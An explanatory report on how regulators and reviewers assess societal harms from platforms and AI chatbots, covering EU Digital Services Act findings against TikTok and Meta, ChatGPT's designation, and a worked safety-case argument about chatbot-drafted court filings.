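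TikTok had also set something that looks like a tolerance margin, but it limited how far usage could fall. According to documents quoted in the lawsuits, its managers would accept tools for limiting screen time only if they reduced the time minors and heavy users spent on the app by no more than 5 per cent. The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than about 242 minutes a day on TikTok. A 5 per cent cut for someone at that level would be 12 minutes, leaving almost four hours a day.

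Chapman and Steinberg report that often fewer than 2 per cent of minors adopted the companies' main safety features. Meta correctly predicted that 99 per cent of teenagers would not turn on an optional reminder to take a break.

Most of the released documents support the people suing, and the companies argue that they have not yet had a full chance to present their own evidence. Some documents are several years old and describe features that have since changed. These are good reasons not to treat the figures as a fair picture of either platform today. A reviewer can still ask a company what it already measures for business purposes, and why those figures are missing from its safety argument.

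### The Commission's preliminary findings

The Commission has told both TikTok and Meta that it believes they are breaking the DSA. These findings are preliminary, so the companies can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the final decision goes against a company, the Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover.

The European Commission issued its first finding about TikTok's design on 6 February 2026, covering features such as endless scrolling, autoplaying videos and push notifications. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the Commission objected that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users, and that people could easily dismiss its screen-time tools. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU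 Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* that the Commission told Meta to turn off endless scrolling and automatic playback by default, and puts the largest possible fine at about $12 billion. Later that month, the Commission objected to TikTok's settings for children's accounts (IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026)).

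The European Commission's finding of 6 November dealt with repetition in TikTok's feed, which *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* calls "rabbit holes". Officials told journalists, including Martin, that they had deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, and had analysed about 20,000 of them with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026)).

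Investigators therefore looked at the videos that TikTok's removal figures leave out. If they measured correctly, their work is good evidence that the feed still repeats itself, but much weaker evidence of how many people the repetition harms. Finding that out would take a study of users, but the Commission may be able to win without one. It can establish a breach of Article 34 by showing that TikTok's assessment was inadequate, and a breach of Article 35 by showing that the safeguards don't work.

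Outsiders will find the investigation hard to check because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't adapt to them. TikTok can examine the file, but independent researchers can't repeat the tests. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing the methods it used in a past test and using different ones in the next.

The law firm Slaughter and May objects that companies cannot know what the law expects. The DSA mentions addictive design only in its recitals, the introductory passages that have no legal force of their own, and not in Articles 34 or 35. *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) replies in effect that the duty has always covered the design of a service as well as its content. That is a fair reading of Article 34. But the objection has some force on numerical limits. TikTok has not published how much repetition it tolerates, and the Commission's notice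 doesn't give a figure either.

The most recent finding, on 3 December 2026, concerned scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports. If the Commission is right, four years of assessment did little to reduce the risk, even though scams are an easier case than institutional erosion because victims can often name the advertisement and the amount they lost.

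None of these findings were final decisions when the Commission announced them, and the cases have no fixed deadlines. Ströbele Romero reported on 6 November that the proceedings over TikTok's design were still running, as were similar ones against Meta and Snapchat. One dispute with TikTok, over advertising transparency, ended in December 2025 when the company made binding commitments. That month the Commission also fined X €120 million, but for misleading verification badges and poor transparency, not for its assessment of systemic risk. On the day of the scam finding, Euronews also reported that Meta must make it easier for users to report illegal content, a separate duty from assessing risk (*Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules*, 2026).

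### What OpenAI has to assess

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brought an AI chatbot under the Digital Services Act's systemic-risk duties. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The company must assess and reduce risks in all four of the law's groups, pay for audits and open its data to researchers.

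Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI should examine how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources, since this affects which publishers people see. If ChatGPT answers a question using a local newspaper's report and few users visit the newspaper's site, the newspaper loses income that pays for further reporting. OpenAI could measure how often users follow links to sources and how that varies between large and small publishers. It will also have to account for the advertising it recently announced for ChatGPT in Europe.

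So far OpenAI has published its user numbers and the transparency reports that the DSA requires of ordinary search engines. Those reports mainly cover topics such as moderation and don't assess systemic risk. The public may have to wait for the first assessment, because the law lets a company publish it up to three months after receiving its audit report.

The designation is based on the 159.1 million people a month in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. Many conversations involve no web search, and it is unclear whether the duties cover them. For example, a tenant might ask ChatGPT to look up the time limit for reclaiming a deposit and then to draft the claim. The first request is a search, but the second, which adds to the court's work, may not be.

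Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. They also see a way to include the chat function, because Article 34 covers a service's "related systems" and the chat function is arguably one. Until the Commission or a court decides whether it is included, OpenAI could write an assessment that omits most of what people do with a chatbot, including drafting and companionship.

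The threshold of 45 million users creates another gap. Twelve legal drafting tools with 10 million users each could together lead to more court claims than ChatGPT does, but none would reach the threshold. The same gap applies to tools that other companies build on OpenAI's models, because these are separate services.

### The EU's code for AI models

Another European law, the AI Act, covers the models underneath such products. It also uses the term "systemic risk", but for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

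Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. That would cover a chatbot with secret political instructions, but not one that honestly drafts too many court claims.

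When companies look for other systemic risks, they must also consider a longer list that includes public mental health, freedom of expression, democratic processes and the concentration of power. If a company considers one of these and concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, it does not have to carry out the full analysis. Under the code, a fast harm is more likely to count as a systemic risk than a slow one, but so is a harm that builds up or is hard to reverse.

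In one respect the code is closer to a safety case than the DSA is, because a company has to decide in advance what level of risk it will accept and then explain to the EU's AI Office why its model stays within that level. For risks involving weapons, the company can support its explanation with tests of the model. No comparable test exists for risks to democratic processes, so a company that took the longer list seriously would need the population studies and monitoring that epidemiologists and drug regulators use.

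### Rules that wait for a single incident

Other AI laws require companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, targets catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk as one that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded control.

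Harm that accumulates across many cases does not fit this wording. Suppose bad medical advice from a chatbot leads to one death a week. After a year, 52 people have died, which is more than the law's threshold, but each death is a separate incident. Or suppose slower courts cost a million people $2,000 each. The total is $2 billion, but there is no incident to report, and most of the loss is not damage to property.

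The wording is narrow so that a company can tell when it has to report. SB 53 gives it 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident. But nobody discovers a rise in overturned judgments on a particular day, because the evidence accumulates gradually as the confidence interval narrows.

The AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly. It sets no minimum number of victims and includes harm that a system causes indirectly, such as a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. But someone still has to connect an incident to the harm, which is impossible when the harm is visible only in aggregate.

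A law could solve this by requiring a report when a measure crosses a set threshold instead. For example, a company might have to report within 15 days if the share of its users' claims that courts reject rises by more than two percentage points in a year. Regulators would then have a date and a figure to check, even if no one could identify anyone the product had harmed.

### Who studies AI's effects on society

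All these rules depend on somebody collecting the evidence. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues reviewed 186 reports that developers had released with their models and 183 post-release evaluations, and interviewed developers. The developers' own reporting on social impact was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time.

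Academics and nonprofit groups did more thorough work on bias, harmful content and whether models serve some groups better than others. But they could not replace developers on subjects such as the origin of training data or the labour behind content moderation, because only developers have that information. In interviews, developers said they often gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

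The gap is wider for institutions than these results suggest, because the survey covered subjects such as bias, privacy and energy use. A developer could report fully on all of them without knowing how many court claims its model drafts. From January 2027, vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI, and their first dispute may well be over whether drafting a court claim counts as part of a search engine.

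## A worked argument about one chatbot and the courts, with a reviewer's objections

People now use chatbots to draft a noticeable share of court filings, and courts keep detailed enough records for researchers to measure some of the effects. The evidence isn't enough to determine whether any one product is harmful, but it shows what a safety argument about a drafting chatbot would have to address.

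### Invented citations

The best-known problem is the invented citation, a reference to a judgment that does not exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such errors. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that it held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90 per cent of them written that year. By April 2026 it had passed 1,300, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts American decisions involving a lawyer, which rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by early October 2026.

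Counts vary with the definition. Journalists who searched published judgments from England and Wales found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools (Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026)). Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 by late October, but it covers the whole UK and includes suspected cases.

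None of these counts is a good measure of harm to courts. They depend on judges noticing an error and writing about it, and Charlotin warns that the database doesn't include all fake citations. Some errors are also harder to spot. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes filings that cite a real case but give the wrong page or alter a quotation. If chatbots stopped inventing cases but kept misquoting real ones, the counts could fall while judges spent just as long checking citations.

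### More people without lawyers

The number of filings matters more for a court's workload. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts. For about twenty years, roughly 11 per cent of cases involved someone without a lawyer. In the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8 per cent, and the number of such cases had risen from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Most of the growth came in areas such as civil rights, where the main task is to write a clear account of the facts, while patent cases hardly changed.

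Each case also creates more work. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158 per cent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. A docket entry records an event such as a motion or an order. Yet cases took about as long as before and ended in similar ways. Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the growth, because everyone got access to chatbots at the same time.

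Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations for the rise in filings, which began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households were falling further into debt at the time, and in 2025, federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf cut back.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compares prisoners, who have much less access to chatbots, with other litigants. By 2025, self-representation had risen by 6.6 percentage points more among people outside prison, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier trend. Zhang and colleagues work for an AI company, but their evidence is better than a rise alone, since a change in how courts record cases would probably have affected both groups. The comparison doesn't rule out the economic explanation, because growing debts would lead to far more lawsuits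 outside prison than inside.

It is also unclear how much the new litigants gain. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for signs of AI in complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Complaints with those signs cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. This gap is compatible with Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes barely changed. Only about 14 per cent of the complaints showed signs of AI beyond the level expected from pre-ChatGPT complaints, so a gap of 7.5 points would move the overall dismissal rate by about one point.

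State courts handle most American lawsuits. Excluding debt collection cases, more than a third of the complaints that Stanford researchers examined from Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in 2026 showed signs of AI (KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*). Depending on its settings, one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same Santa Clara complaints (Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*), so the researchers calibrated their method on filings in which judges had already found invented citations.

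Courts have mostly responded to errors in AI filings. heise online reports that a federal court in Oregon imposed sanctions of more than $100,000 on one lawyer, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Judges have also begun to object to the volume of filings. In October, Susan Griffin, an appeal judge in British Columbia, warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*).

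A chatbot could draft so many accurate, relevant claims that the courts fall behind, and a penalty for false citations would not prevent this. A safety argument about that harm has to start from the courts' capacity.

### From the top claim to the evidence

Suppose a country's small-claims courts can handle 100,000 filings a year and would receive 92,000 if nobody used AI. (All the figures for these courts and their chatbots are invented.) Four equally popular chatbots each lead to 3,000 extra filings a year. Each company can truthfully say that its product alone would bring the total to only 95,000. But together they bring it to 104,000, so the backlog grows by 4,000 cases a year.

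The justice ministry divides the 8,000 spare filings equally, so each chatbot may add 2,000. One of the companies then makes a claim in the six-part form described earlier:

> In 2027, this chatbot will lead to no more than 2,000 small-claims filings that people would not have made without AI. The limit covers every version of the product and every filing it helps draft, whether or not the company's terms allow legal use.

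The company wants to use this claim to show that it won't overload the courts, but it also needs evidence for several other claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The courts can handle 100,000 filings a year | Court records from the busiest recent years, when average waits stayed below 30 weeks | Waits that pass 30 weeks at 97,000 filings |
| They would receive 92,000 without AI | A forecast based on filings before chatbots, adjusted for population and household debt | A new law or a recession that adds thousands of claims |
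| This company may add 2,000 | The ministry's written decision | A fifth chatbot that needs a share |
| The chatbot adds no more than 2,000 | A randomised trial | A confidence interval that extends above 2,000 |
| The company would notice an increase and reverse it | Monthly counts, an agreed trigger and a rehearsal of switching off drafting | A failed rehearsal |

Each year about 60,000 of the chatbot's users ask about a dispute that could go to a small-claims court. In the trial, the company turns drafting off for a random 1,600 of them and leaves it on for another 1,600. With the users' consent, the courts count how many people in each group file a claim and tell the company only the totals. In the group with drafting, 192 people (12 per cent) file, compared with 112 (7 per cent) in the group without it. Across all 60,000 users, that difference of 5 percentage points amounts to 3,000 extra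 filings a year, with a confidence interval from 1,800 to 4,200.

Randomising individual users is good enough here because the company is measuring the number of filings, not waiting times, and one person's claim seldom causes a stranger to file.

The company fails, because it has the burden of proof and can't rule out a contribution twice as large as the limit.

The company then changes the chatbot so that, before drafting a claim, it checks whether the time limit has passed, mentions free services that might settle the dispute, and offers to write a letter asking the other side to pay. In a new trial with 8,000 users in each group, 9 per cent of users with the drafting feature file a claim, compared with 7 per cent of those without it. This implies 1,200 extra filings a year, with an interval from 700 to 1,700, and the company passes. The size of the trial mattered as well as the new design,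 because with only 1,600 users in each group, the same filing rates would have given an upper limit of about 2,300.

A year later, the number of filings that courts would receive without AI rises to 94,000. That leaves room for only 6,000 more, so each company's share falls to 1,500. The chatbot hasn't changed and the best estimate is still 1,200, but the upper limit of 1,700 is now above the company's share, so the company has to reopen the claim.

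It could reduce filings further or look for a more precise estimate. If the filing rates stayed the same, it would need about 22,600 users in each group to bring the upper limit down to 1,500. That is three-quarters of everyone who asks the chatbot for this kind of help in a year.

### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. *Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) distinguishes three kinds by what they attack. A reviewer could attack the claim directly, for example by showing that filings jumped by 5,000 wherever the chatbot became available. The reviewer could also attack the evidence, perhaps because the courts failed to recognise users who had changed their names. Or the reviewer could accept the evidence but deny that the claim follows from it, because people who agree to join a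 trial may be unusually keen or reluctant to sue.

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of defeaters, or doubts about the argument, eliminated out of the number identified. This encourages people writing a safety argument to look for doubts, but it is easy to abuse, because a company that eliminates nine trivial doubts and leaves one serious one scores nine out of ten.

One serious objection to the court argument is that the extra filings may come from people using rights they could not afford to use before. In that case, a limit on filings would treat a benefit as a harm. Georgetown Law similarly objects to calling self-represented litigants a "burden". Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard has value even for people who lose, and that more filings can produce more successful claims even if the success rate stays the same.

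The American evidence on this point is mixed. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy describes wins by self-represented litigants as "very, very, very rare". Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented filers with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the fee, fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent. This suggests most of the new filers are not among the poorest.

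The doubt doesn't reduce the courts' workload, but it affects what the company should have to show. The changes to its chatbot prevented 1,800 filings a year. If 30 per cent of those claims would have succeeded, 540 people a year missed out on a case they would have won, unless they settled it another way. A reviewer could ask independent lawyers to assess a sample of the disputes that never reached court and find out how each one ended. If the other side usually paid after receiving a letter, the new design is better for everyone. If people with good claims gave up, the ministry might prefer to hire more judges.

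Another doubt is that rivals may exceed their shares. If the other three chatbots still add 3,000 filings each, the total is 92,000 + 1,200 + 9,000 = 102,200, which overloads the courts even though the company's claim is true. The company can't resolve this doubt by studying its own product, so the ministry has to collect figures from all four.

Rivals' chatbots could also distort the trial, because some of the people who lost access to drafting may have used one instead. In the larger trial, 560 people in that group filed a claim. If 80 of them did so only because a rival's chatbot helped, the rate without AI would have been 6 per cent, not 7. The company's contribution would then be 1,800 filings, with an upper limit of about 2,300, and it would fail.

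Counting filings also assumes that they all take the same amount of work. The chatbot drafts about 4,200 filings a year that people would have made anyway, and up to 1,700 that they would not. If AI-drafted filings take just over 5 per cent more work than others, the added work on those 5,900 filings equals about 300 more filings, enough to bring the 1,700 up to the 2,000 limit. In Shah and Levy's data, docket entries per self-represented case rose by 38 per cent. Entries are an imperfect measure of work, since a scheduling notice takes less time than a ruling, but the margin is small enough that somebody should time a sample of filings.

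Finally, judges might keep up with the extra work by deciding cases less carefully, and only a regular audit of their decisions would reveal it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment, usually because the person sued did not respond. Four per cent of them had defects so serious that the court should not have granted the judgment.

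An audit of 188 cases is too small to reveal a gradual decline. Auditors would need about 1,900 judgments from each year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in serious defects from 4 to 6 per cent. Worledge and colleagues found that AI could help the people who review such cases, reducing errors by up to 62 per cent and time by up to 34 per cent on some tasks. If courts adopted such tools, they might be able to handle more than 100,000 filings, and the ministry would have to recalculate the shares.

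### Recording and answering them

The reviewer records each defeater in a register kept with the safety case, along with the claim it challenges, the evidence that would settle the doubt, and the person who has to supply that evidence. The company can refute the doubt, change the product or the claim, or leave the doubt open and explain why. Someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk has to sign each open entry.

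With invented answers, part of the register might look like this:

| Defeater | Evidence requested | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The changes may stop people with good claims | Lawyers' assessment of disputes that never reached court | Due in June | Open |
| Rivals may exceed their shares | Figures from the other three companies | Two have reported | Open |
| People without drafting may have used a rival | Interviews with the 560 who filed | 12 would not otherwise have filed | Refuted: the upper limit rises only to about 1,800 |
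| AI-drafted filings may take more work | A timed sample | They take 8 per cent longer | Upheld: the upper limit is equivalent to about 2,200 ordinary filings |
| Filings without AI may rise | A new forecast each year | 94,000 | Upheld: the share falls to 1,500 |

Given these answers, the company no longer has an acceptable argument, although it passed its trial. It has to reduce the number of extra filings, make its drafts quicker to process, or persuade the ministry to change the limit.

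Nobody should delete an entry after the company answers it, because new facts can make an old doubt relevant again. The possibility that filings would rise without AI was harmless while the forecast was 92,000. A new reviewer who could see the old entry would know to check the forecast again.

### How a safety case turns into paperwork

A register is useless if nobody reads it. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had produced a safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry's report, that the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the design flaws behind the fire, and that the people responsible had wasted it.

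Most of them assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had been flying for more than thirty years, so they treated the safety case as a way of documenting what they already believed. BAE Systems presented its work as complete in 2004, although it had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified. It did not tell its customer how large the gaps were. QinetiQ, the defence company acting as independent adviser, supported the work without checking it properly.

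Feakins and colleagues warn that AI safety cases could also become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that only confirms its authors' beliefs. They cite a published argument that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. It links evidence directly to that claim without explaining why the evidence is sufficient. They also object that AI safety cases tend to argue that a finished system is safe because tests before release found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers rely on safety decisions made throughout the design as well as on tests.

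The chatbot company could have estimated its effect on the courts while designing the drafting feature, and might then have added the check on time limits before anyone used the product. A reviewer should be suspicious if the company wrote its safety case after setting a release date, or if every defeater in the register came from the company's own staff.

Haddon-Cave wanted shorter safety cases and recommended calling them "risk cases", to make authors think about danger instead of reassurance. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases. A new name probably wouldn't have helped much, since the Nimrod team had recorded open hazards and failed to deal with them.

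### When doubt is a tactic

The tobacco industry abused doubt in the opposite way, by raising questions it did not want answered. In January 1954, American cigarette companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers that scientists disagreed about the cause of lung cancer, and promised to pay for research. They then spent decades insisting the case against smoking was unproven. The cigarette company Brown & Williamson described the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a US federal judge ruled that the major companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking.

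Some of the doubts were reasonable, such as the one about inhaling, which Doll and Hill had raised themselves. But the companies were dishonest in demanding more evidence when no amount would have changed their position.

A chatbot company could try the same tactic when filings rise, blaming the economy, then the ministry's forecast, then the courts' record-keeping. Any of these explanations could be true. Georgetown Law's objections about debt and federal enforcement are legitimate because researchers can test them. If debt explains the rise in self-representation, the rise should be largest where debts grew fastest, even among people who don't use AI.

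Opponents can abuse doubt too. Because the company has the burden of proof, a rival could keep the company's product off the market by inventing a new defeater each time the company answered the last one. A reviewer can limit both abuses by asking whoever raises a doubt what result would settle it and how much the doubt could change the estimate. If the upper limit is 1,700 filings and the share is 2,000, a doubt that could add 50 filings can wait, but one that could add 400 can't, because it could push the total above the share.

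An agreed trigger, which Merck and the FDA lacked, would also stop a company from gaining by prolonging the argument. For example, the company might have to hold its number of users steady until a serious doubt is resolved.

### A reviewer's checklist

- What result would show that the top claim is false, and who could observe it in time?
- Does the claim cover what people actually do with the product, including uses the company forbids?
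- What would have happened without this product, and what would have happened without its rivals as well?
- Who chose the limit, and did anyone responsible for the institution agree to it?
- Is the whole confidence interval within the limit, or only the best estimate?
- Who adds up the contributions of all the companies?
- What could get worse without changing the indicator, and for whom?
- Which outside figures does the argument depend on, and how large a change would reopen it?
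- Has anyone practised withdrawing the product?
- Who looked for defeaters, and who accepted the risk from those still open?
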